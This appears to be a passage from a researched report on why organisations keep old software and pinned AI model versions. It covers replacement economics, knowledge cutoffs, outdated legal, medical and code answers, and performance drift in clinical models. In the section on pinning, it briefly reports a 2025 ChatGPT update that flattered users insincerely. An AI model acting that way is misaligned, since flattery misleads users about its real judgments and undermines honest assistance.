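Managers who keep an old system usually have an argument, and it is a reasonable one:

1. The system works.
2. Changing it brings risk.
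3. The money and staff have better uses.
4. So the organisation should leave it alone for now.

"It works" can mean that someone has measured the results recently, or only that nobody has complained. For more than four months, the laboratory in Sheffield believed that PathLAN worked while it was giving women wrong risk estimates. With AI models, the weaker meaning is common. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor how their models performed in use. When an organisation does measure and the results are good, the claim is sound, and for a stable task it may stay sound for decades.

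There is plenty of evidence that changing a system is risky. Parnas notes that in the software industry's early years, observers documented systems in which each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error. GAO looked at 16 federal efforts to acquire critical systems, most of them replacements for old ones, and found many at high risk of technical problems, security threats or budget overruns. But keeping the old version avoids these risks only if it never has to change, and few organisations have that option. Most must change it now or later, when the staff who understood it may have left and more changes have piled up. Robbes and colleagues concluded that the longer projects put off moving to a newer version, the more expensive the move becomes.

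The financial argument for keeping old systems is stronger than advocates of modernisation tend to admit, and an official who doubted in 2018 that replacement would soon pay for itself has been right so far. A US federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects by June 2025. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that 11 of them had saved $13.5 million in total. Of the six completed projects that had promised savings, four had missed their targets or were about to, partly because moving to the new system cost more than planned. Most of the expected savings are not due until 2027 or later, so the final result may be much better. Another 37 projects never promised savings because they had other purposes, such as security.

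In any given year, each premise can be true and the conclusion to keep the old version "for now" can be reasonable. The problem arises when an organisation draws the same conclusion every year.

### Ten years of sensible delay

Suppose a company could replace an old system today for $400,000. The price rises by $20,000 a year as more of the company's other software comes to depend on the old system. Because of extra support and manual corrections, the old system costs $50,000 more to run in the first year than a new one would, and this extra cost rises by $10,000 a year. Each manager runs the department for two years, and the company judges them by what the department spends in that time.

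| Manager | Years | Price of replacing at the start | Extra cost of keeping for two years | Saved by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | $400,000 | $110,000 | $290,000 |
| B | 3–4 | $440,000 | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| C | 5–6 | $480,000 | $190,000 | $290,000 |
| D | 7–8 | $520,000 | $230,000 | $290,000 |
| E | 9–10 | $560,000 | $270,000 | $290,000 |

Each manager saves the department $290,000 by waiting, and by the company's standard none of them has made a mistake. Over the ten years, however, the company pays $950,000 in extra costs and still has the old system, which would now cost $600,000 to replace. Replacing it at the start for $400,000 would have avoided both expenses.

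Delaying the replacement was still a bad decision, even though the company could have earned something with the $400,000 in the meantime and a system bought in year 1 would be ten years old by the end. If the company's money earns 8% a year elsewhere, the extra costs alone are worth about $595,000 in year-1 money, before counting the replacement it still has to buy.

If the extra cost stayed at $50,000 a year, its year-1 value would be about $336,000, and keeping the old system for ten years could be the better choice. A company can tell which case it is in only if someone adds up the yearly costs, and none of the five managers here had a reason to. The calculation also leaves out rare, expensive failures. Including them would make delay look worse for the company but would hardly change the calculation for a manager who expects to have left by then.

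### Why customers pin AI models

Pinning a model means naming an exact snapshot instead of an alias. Customers of AI vendors delay upgrading for the usual reasons and for some that are specific to models.

The most immediate reason to keep an old version in service is stable output. Other software often reads a model's answers, and it may fail if their format changes slightly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly have noticed the marks, but software that ran the answer directly as code would have stopped working.

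"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" is best known for finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The first draft reported a fall from about 98% to 2%, but it had tested the model only on primes. Critics pointed out that the model had mostly switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", and had not been good at the task in either month. GPT-3.5 improved at it over the same period. The study is good evidence that behaviour can change sharply under one model name, but poor evidence that models get worse with age.

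The same problem still occurs with newer models. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that was meant to make its personality feel more intuitive, but it flattered users insincerely. Murphy and Underwood cite it as an example of how a model-quality problem can get past even sophisticated testing. Since people can also grow less satisfied with an unchanged model, as the Chatbot Arena voters did, pinning at least lets a customer rule out new weights as the cause when complaints start.

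Pinning also preserves the value of test results. If the invented insurer moves to another snapshot and the two versions give different answers on 6% of its 4,000 test claims, adjusters have to read 240 claims to see which version was right. At ten minutes each, that takes 40 hours. The prompt probably needs attention too, because staff adjusted its wording until the old version behaved well. For example, an instruction added to make the old version less cautious may make the new one reckless.

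Finally, some customers need to reproduce results. A scientist may have to repeat an analysis from a published paper, and an insurer may have to explain to a regulator why it rejected a claim last year. Pinning helps, but it does not guarantee the same answer because, as Anthropic warns, the software around the weights can still change. Murphy and Underwood complain that a system named "GPT-4o" may be different at 18:16 from what it was at 16:18, which is an exaggeration for a pinned snapshot. An organisation that keeps downloaded weights and the software that runs them has a much better chance of repeating an old result.

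D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this trade-off in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), before any of these products existed. They wrote that changing one input to a model may change how it relies on all the others, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They counted this as a source of technical debt, meaning the future work created by shortcuts that a team takes now. One of their remedies was for a team to keep a fixed copy of data that another team might change. They warned that the copy could go stale and that somebody would have to maintain several versions.

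A customer who pins a snapshot of a hosted model makes the same trade-off but can't retrain the model when its data goes stale. Sculley and colleagues had in mind teams that trained their own models and could retrain them. About a decade after their Google paper, Murphy and Underwood still listed model versioning and monitoring among the field's unsolved problems.

### Whether AI agents make old code cheap to replace

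Organisations delay replacing old versions partly because replacement is expensive, but AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little help, may be lowering that cost. One measured case is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in "Rewriting Bun in Rust" how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but the program is public and anyone can run it.

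Bun was a favourable case in some ways. Its code was only a few years old, and its author was available to answer questions. Its automated tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can check a Rust version as well as a Zig one. A 40-year-old COBOL system in a government agency may have no such tests, and the people who knew why it handles some payments differently may have retired. Besides rewriting the code, the agency has to convert decades of records, keep paying people in the meantime, and eventually switch off the old system. GAO found that some modernisation plans left out that last step.

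GAO's figures stop in the first half of 2025, before the tools of 2026 existed, so they can't show how much agents would help. Agents may well help with COBOL in particular, because they can read old languages that few programmers still learn and can write the documentation that programmers often put off. Parnas once asked a student to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student read every routine carefully and suggested some changes, after which the program worked again. Agents make such careful reading much easier, but they also make ignorant surgery easier if an organisation accepts thousands of changes that none of its staff understand.

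Falling prices can strengthen the case for waiting. In the ten-year example, keeping the old system for the first two years costs the company $110,000. If agents bring the price of replacement below $290,000 by then, the company was right to wait, as were many of the countries that started their year 2000 repairs late. However, the company has to buy the replacement once the price has fallen, and the next manager will be just as tempted to put it off.

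Agents save less when an organisation replaces an AI model than when it replaces old code, because they can't translate the model's weights into a newer model. An agent can rewrite the software that calls the model, adapt the prompt and run the old tests on the new version in an afternoon. But testing the new version requires knowing the right answers. The insurer has them for its 4,000 car and home claims, because adjusters decided those claims years ago. It has none for the farm claims it took on in June, and an agent could only guess what an adjuster would have decided.

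## Use after the knowledge cutoff

When an organisation keeps using an old model, the model's knowledge still stops at about its knowledge cutoff. If a task depends on newer facts, the model can fail without any visible error.

### How training text fixes the present

A language model learns from text written at many different times, often undated, and tends to reproduce the claims that appear most often. If a safety limit changed shortly before the cutoff, and the training data contains 1,000 pages with the old limit and 30 with the new one, the model will probably give the old limit.

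Older information tends to appear more often in training text. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the public training text of the open model OLMo 2 for the titles of medical reviews. The number of mentions fell almost steadily with each later year of publication, because older reviews had had more time to spread across the web.

The year that a model's verb tenses imply is the present also comes from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured this implied year by giving models phrases such as "In 2021 there", with different years, and checking whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The implied current year is the first one for which the past tense is no longer more likely. Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, it differed from the true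 end of the training data by an average of 10 months.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Vendors publish a cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of a particular subject may end much earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well models predicted each version. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

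Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Developers take most of their text from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public websites. A crawl made in 2023 contains many old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and developers' duplicate filters miss copies that differ slightly.

The gap between a model's stated and effective cutoffs depends on the subject. Each revision of an encyclopedia article or a tax code leaves behind an outdated version that a model can learn from, so a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 could give tax advice based on the rules of 2022. Newspaper articles stay the same after publication, and for *New York Times* articles the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones.

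*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped sharply for events after September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell for events from February 2023 onward and collapsed for events from December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest that the February 2023 drop may come from separate stages of training. However, models from nine companies show a drop in that month, so the cause may instead be the questions or the web text that all these companies use.

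A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after that date, which matters when testing whether a model can predict the future.

### Why a model does not know the date

Without a date in its input, a frozen model can only produce a year that seems likely given its training text. *Temporal Context Injection* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that chat products avoid this by adding today's date to the prompt and sometimes providing a search tool. A company that builds a model into its own software has to check whether anything gives the model the current date.

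Sometimes the vendor adds a date to the prompt without the customer asking. In the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer who needed repeatable tests described telling several OpenAI models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and reported high confidence.

A date in the prompt is also fixed when the prompt is written. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that models can receive timestamps but cannot observe how much time passes while they work. In a task that runs for days, the surrounding software has to keep supplying the time.

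### Three errors after the cutoff

The simplest error is a missing fact. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it did not know. For events after its last drop in scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, which is harmless. Gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and answered most of the rest wrongly. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models in the test declined 13%.

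An outdated fact is more dangerous than a missing one because the model has an answer that used to be right. The same researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no warning that its information might be out of date.

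The third error is a wrong background expectation, such as assuming that little time has passed since training. In the verb-tense study, researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a target year given in its prompt. Across 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right only 1.7% of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year, and its tenses matched that year 53% of the time. Most target years were far from the present, so the test exaggerates the problem for a two-year-old model.

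In a thread on Google's forum, *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a user showed a model a computer log dated 2026, and the model treated the date as a bug. This is one person's report, but it shows how a wrong expectation about the date can spoil a task unrelated to current events.

### German statutes

Law is a good field for measuring superseded facts because each version of a statute has a known start date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a model to write 697 questions about changes to six German statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked the questions and kept 312. In 115 of these, the right answer depended on a change made after November 2024, by which time the tested models' knowledge had ended. The other 197 were about past events to which an older version of the law applied.

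One question is about a tenant who objected to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. Another is about a police officer who ordered a blood test for a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, which was unlawful until August of that year.

The researchers tested each model alone, with web search, and with two systems that retrieve statutes from a database. Both systems first find the date of the events in the question and discard every version of the law not in force on that date. One system then picks the passages most similar to the question, and the other lets the model choose from the statute's table of contents. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers with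 a fully correct conclusion, excluding 84 harder questions that combined several provisions.

| Model | Law that applies | Alone | Web search | Database filtered by date (similar passages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35 | 64 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37 | 40 | 50 |

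Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about 50% right. ChatGPT-5.1 alone did worse than that on new law, probably because the old rule often leads to the opposite conclusion. Its legal reasoning was not fully correct in any of the 115 answers. The prompt gave the models a sentence to use when they lacked information. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

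Web search helped less than the database and was unreliable for older events. With search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to search engines favouring recent pages and so returning the current statute even when an old one applies. The choice between the two database systems made little difference, but removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy on a subset of questions.

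Even with the database, the two models tested on new law gave fully correct reasoning in only about half of their answers. Every test question also contained a date that simple software could find, but a real client may not mention one.

### Medical answers that changed

Vladika and colleagues built their questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions as new evidence arrives. Their larger set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The smaller set, MedChangeQA, has the 512 questions whose verdict changed. For example, in 2011 reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

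Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time, so this figure is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it seems. The models' explanations are better evidence, because they often cited reviews that were many years old. The models also scored worse on questions from every year after 2016 than on questions from any earlier year.

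Most of the new verdicts dated from before 2023, when the models' training data ended. A model can therefore have outdated information even when the update was published well before its cutoff.

### Withdrawn functions and model names

Models also suggest outdated code, because programmers often leave deprecated functions in place and models learn from that code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 25 to 38% of the calls that models suggested for eight Python libraries were deprecated. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the main cause was the age of the training data.

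A more recent test, *LibEvoBench* (2026), separated functions that had changed between library versions from those that had not. For most models, accuracy on the changed functions fell for newer versions, while accuracy on the unchanged ones hardly moved. Telling the model which version to write for made no measurable difference in any model family.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes several ways to keep models from using deprecated functions. One tool keeps a list of these functions and their replacements. When a model writes a function on the list, the tool deletes everything from that point, inserts the replacement and has the model continue. This works only for functions that someone has listed. Other methods edit the model's weights so that it is more likely to write the new function, or train it to stop producing the old one.

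If most of the example code in a coding model's training data calls an older AI model that the vendor has since deprecated, the coding model is likely to write the older model's name into new programs. Those programs work until the vendor shuts the older model down. If the vendor has already done so, the first request fails and the programmer finds out immediately.

### What live search repairs

Search can supply facts that a model never learned, so it is the best repair for missing facts. To correct a superseded fact, several things have to go right in order:

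1. The model, or the software around it, has to recognise that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search can miss questions that depend on time without mentioning it, as the question about lead did.
2. The search has to return the version that applies, which web search often failed to do for old German law.
3. The model has to follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with what the model learned.
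4. The model has to carry the change through the whole answer.

Researchers call the situation in the third step a knowledge conflict. Vladika and colleagues added the summary of the first paper found by a medical search engine to each of their changed questions. Five models improved by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy, but the best scored only about 42. The first search result may have been the wrong paper, so this test can't distinguish poor search results from models ignoring good ones.

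*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, giving them both the old recommendation and the updated guideline text. GPT-5 graded most of the answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. Typical errors were leaving out a condition on who should get the treatment or giving the wrong strength of recommendation.

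Incomplete answers are often still safe, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But when two clinicians checked 300 answers, mostly from a much smaller model, they judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling the small model to put the new text first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully applied the change.

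### What a supplied date repairs

With a date in the prompt, a model can state the date, work out someone's age and take into account that its information may be old. The model can calculate that 20 months have passed, but the date gives it no information about what happened in them. The insurer's assistant could have the correct date, June 2026, and still apply the write-off threshold that a state replaced in March. The verb-tense study found that the date also leaves some of the model's expectations unchanged.

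The information supplied to the model also has to be correct. In another OpenAI forum thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer complained that the vendor's built-in prompt gave the model today's date and a cutoff that was too early. Another user had got the model to recall news from as late as June 2025 without search. If the prompt states a cutoff that is a year too early, the model may decline questions it could have answered.

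### What retraining repairs

Training a new version on newer text adds recent facts and moves forward the date the model treats as the present. Only customers who switch to the new version benefit, and that version's knowledge starts to age before its release. The training data also still includes old text, which may outnumber the text that reflects a recent change. Newer training doesn't reliably help with the blood-test question, because a model that has learned the current law has to set that law aside to answer it.

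Editing the weights takes less compute than retraining but changes less of the model's behavior. In the verb-tense study, edits aimed at the tenses moved the year they implied to within six years of the target, but the model still gave the old year when asked. Edits aimed at the stated year did not change the tenses.

Researchers have also tried to update models for later periods without new data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained models on successive months or years of data, saved the weights at each stage, and used them to estimate weights suited to future data. The tasks included predicting news text and classifying academic papers and satellite images.

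One method averaged the past copies, and another shrank all the latest weights by the same factor. A third extended the latest trend:

new weight = latest weight + α × (latest weight − previous weight)

If a weight was 0.50 last month and 0.53 this month, and α, which sets how far to extend the latest change, is 1, the estimate for next month is 0.56. No method consistently beat using the latest copy. Shrinking the weights helped with news text but did worse on other tasks. When the researchers deliberately used future data to find the best α, it was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that moving back towards the older weights worked better than following the trend.

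These models had at most 770 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial ones, but the researchers' main argument does not depend on size. Past data cannot show how the world will change unless someone makes an assumption about the change, and that assumption can expire too. A model trained once in January 2012 had 30% higher perplexity on later news than one updated every month. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

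### Uses that have no search

Search has made the cutoff matter much less for people who use a chatbot that looks things up, but a company that calls a model from its own software gets search only if the company sets it up. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists web search as a tool that models can accept and that a customer's administrator can disable. DeepSeek v3.2 had no search of its own, so Prior and colleagues ran the searches separately and pasted in the results.

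Many embedded uses also involve no question that would prompt a search. Software that sorts claims, extracts names from contracts or routes customer emails gives the model a document and gets back a category or a few fields. Code completion is similar. *LibEvoBench* tested its models without tools because outdated code can pass automatic checks, so nothing prompts a search for the right function. Some models, such as those inside certain devices, have no network connection.

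Other companies could add search but have reasons not to. Each search takes time and costs money, which adds up over millions of short requests. Search also partly defeats the purpose of pinning a snapshot, because results change from day to day and the insurer could get a different answer for the same claim next week.

The dated database from the statute study suits these uses better than open web search. The insurer could store each state's write-off rules with the dates on which they apply, and its software could add the right rule to every request so that the model doesn't have to search for it. Someone would have to enter each new law before it takes effect.

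## Use outside the conditions a model was tested for

Supplying current facts doesn't help when a model receives cases unlike those it was tested on. The insurer could give its assistant every state's write-off rules and still not know how well the assistant sorts claims for barns and tractors. A hospital can have the same problem without changing how it uses its model, because its patients change.

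### What a test result covers

A model's validated domain has three parts. The population is the group the test cases came from, in the proportions in which they appeared. The task is the question the model answers and how people use the answer. The conditions include the equipment, how staff record data, and when the testers collected the cases.

A change in any of these conditions takes the model outside its domain, even if its inputs look familiar. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a model that drafts messages for a clinician to review. Evidence that it does this well does not show that it can safely advise patients on its own.

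A model's test accuracy is an average over the cases in the test set, so it depends on the proportion of each kind of case. Suppose a model that reads X-rays is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 87.5%. If older patients later make up 80% of the hospital's cases, accuracy falls to 83%, even though the model does as well as before on each group.

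A single case can also fall outside the tested conditions, such as a child's scan sent to a model for adults. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes these anomalies from drift. An anomaly can cause a sudden, confident error in one case, while drift usually lowers performance gradually across many cases.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for everything a model receives about a case, and y for the right answer. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is how common each right answer is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each right answer for a given input. Drift has three basic forms:

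1. The inputs change. P(x) differs from what it was in the test, while P(y|x) stays the same. In medicine, a model developed on elderly patients may start to receive younger ones whose illnesses follow the same rules. The insurer's farm claims are roughly this kind of change.
2. The outcome rates change. P(y) differs, while P(x|y), the way cases with a given answer look, stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, and a hailstorm writes off more cars than usual.
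3. The relation between input and answer changes. P(y|x) differs, so the same input now has a different right answer. A new clinical guideline can change who counts as ill, and the March law changed which damaged cars count as write-offs.

Staff can detect a change in inputs without knowing any right answers, by comparing recent inputs with the test data. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that measures the difference as a distance from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. A large distance is a reason to test the model again, but the model may still handle the new inputs well.

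The third kind may not show up in the inputs. The insurer's claims looked the same after the March law as before it, so only a comparison with correct decisions could reveal the assistant's errors. Correct answers often arrive late. For example, nobody can fully check a prediction about the next twelve months until they have passed.

A change in outcome rates falls between the two, because staff can sometimes infer it from the model's own output.

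### One alert at two disease rates

Suppose a model alerts hospital staff to patients with a dangerous infection. It flags 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of uninfected patients unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients when the prevalence, the share who are infected, is 10% and when it is 2%.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
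| Infected patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Uninfected patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 2% prevalence, about six alerts in seven are false, and nurses may reasonably start to ignore them. The model has not changed, and the sensitivity and specificity in its test report are still correct. In a real hospital, both figures can also change, for example if the remaining infections are milder and harder to spot.

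A change in the share of patients the model flags can indicate a change in prevalence. The model flags 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so the share it flags is 0.1 + 0.7 × prevalence. If that share falls from 17% to 11.4%, prevalence has fallen from 10% to 2%. This inference works only while the model still flags infected patients at the rate it did in the test.

The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of model quality, misses this kind of change because it measures only ranking and does not depend on how common the condition is. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

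A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the actual ones, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models' ranking of patients by risk stayed stable, but their calibration worsened. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* links growing overprediction of risk to falling event rates.

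### How quickly models age

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest measurements of model ageing, using records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, from 2005 to 2021. The researchers picked one visit per patient at random and trained models to use the previous year's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide in the following year.

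The researchers built models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on later years' patients. They compared each old model with one trained in the year of the test:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

The loss is the percentage by which the old model's advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 0.50) falls short of the new model's. If the new model has an AUC of 0.80 and the loss is 17%, the old model's AUC is about 0.75.

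| Training method | AUC on patients from the same year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Newest year's data only | 0.763 | over 17% |
| All years up to then, pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| ADAPT, the researchers' own method | 0.815 | 7.7% |
| Maximin, an older cautious method | 0.730 | 5.2% |

ADAPT combines models from past years with the current one and is designed to handle the worst plausible mixture of them. Maximin's performance declined the least over time, partly because it was the weakest method on current patients and so had the least room to decline.

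When the researchers tested the Boston models on different patients at Duke University's hospitals, the models trained on one year's data lost 11.5% after only two years.

The eight-year figures come from only a few pairs of years, and every pair spans the 2015 American switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, so much of the loss may be due to the switch. The study also included 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one, which hides any change in the real rate of attempts. It therefore measures how well old models rank patients, but provides little evidence about whether their predicted risks are accurate.

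Performance fell less in shorter studies. Guan and colleagues report that Young and Steele (2022) analysed 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals between 2016 and 2018. They trained four models to predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, and tracked the models' performance for two and a half years. The models remained effective for over a year but gradually declined until retraining was justified.

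The Maryland study also found that ten-fold cross-validation was a poor guide to long-term reliability. In this standard test, developers train on nine-tenths of the data, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every tenth. The training and test cases usually come from the same period, so the method can't measure how a model's performance changes as it ages.

Risk models for British heart surgery show a similarly slow decline in performance. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used data from 227,087 adult operations at 42 hospitals. The patient died in 2.76% of them. The researchers trained five kinds of model on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on those from January 2017 to March 2019. They scored each model by combining five measures, including ranking, calibration and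 usefulness for decisions.

Between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019, the best model's combined score fell by 0.029, to 0.716, but it remained the best. EuroSCORE II, an established risk score based on 18 facts about the patient, fell by only 0.014 but was far worse throughout. The sharpest drops coincided with changes in the mix of operations, such as the share that were urgent.

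All the declines were statistically significant, but with this many patients even a small decline would be. When the researchers extended the trends to 2030, they judged the loss of practical benefit clinically significant for one neural network but not for the best model. A straight line from 27 months of data is a weak basis for an eleven-year forecast, though it gives some idea of how fast performance declines.

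Some models degrade much faster. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built replicas of commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a decade, one replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is barely better than guessing.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a milder decline in a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from those years and from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients in the later period, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the other 89.

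Other models perform almost as well years after training. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) tested eight intensive-care models on the same patients from 2016. The researchers had trained each model on a similar number of patients from a different year between 2008 and 2015. The models trained on more recent years did only slightly better.

Outside medicine, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found in *Drift Happens* that how quickly accuracy fell depended on the task and the model. They trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. Accuracy on later years was 13.9 points lower for one of the most accurate designs but only 7.1 points lower for a very simple one. The accurate models relied more on small details, which changed with hairstyles, clothing and image quality.

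When sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most models lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. This probably understates ageing, because all the models used language software pretrained on a large body of general text, some of it written after many of the training periods ended.

These results show that models decline at different rates. The heart surgery and Maryland models lost little performance in two years, but a change in how hospitals record diagnoses can make a model worse immediately. An organisation therefore has to measure the decline of its own model, because a review schedule designed for another task may be much too infrequent or needlessly expensive.

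### A sepsis alert during COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospitals paused the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product that scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Their first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier, and nurses had reported too many alerts.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the model produced 953 alerts a day for 10,159 patients. Three weeks after it, the model produced 1,363 alerts a day for 6,634 patients. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

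The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. If sepsis had become more common and nothing else had changed, a larger share of the alerts would have been correct, as in the calculation above.

Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with a viral disease. The pandemic had changed the patient population, the conditions and which alerts were useful.

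Michigan could react within weeks because the change produced too many alerts, which nurses were bound to notice. A change that produces too few alerts, as PathLAN's fault did, gives staff less work and no reason to complain.

### Credit scores for American mortgages

One hospital group could switch off the sepsis alert on its own, but some old models are part of rules that a whole industry follows. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy home loans from American lenders. For decades they required a credit score from a single model, Classic FICO, for every borrower who had one, according to *Credit Scores* by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) dates their reliance on the model to the late 1990s.

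A 2018 law required FHFA to set up a process for approving newer models. In 2022, the agency announced its approval of two, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T. Both use 24 months of a borrower's debt history instead of the debts on a single date, and can take rent payments into account.

FHFA had planned to phase out Classic FICO and require both new scores in the last quarter of 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement*. It later decided to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for now.

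In April 2026, FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced the first new mortgage credit scores in decades. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders but lets lenders that aren't ready keep using Classic FICO.

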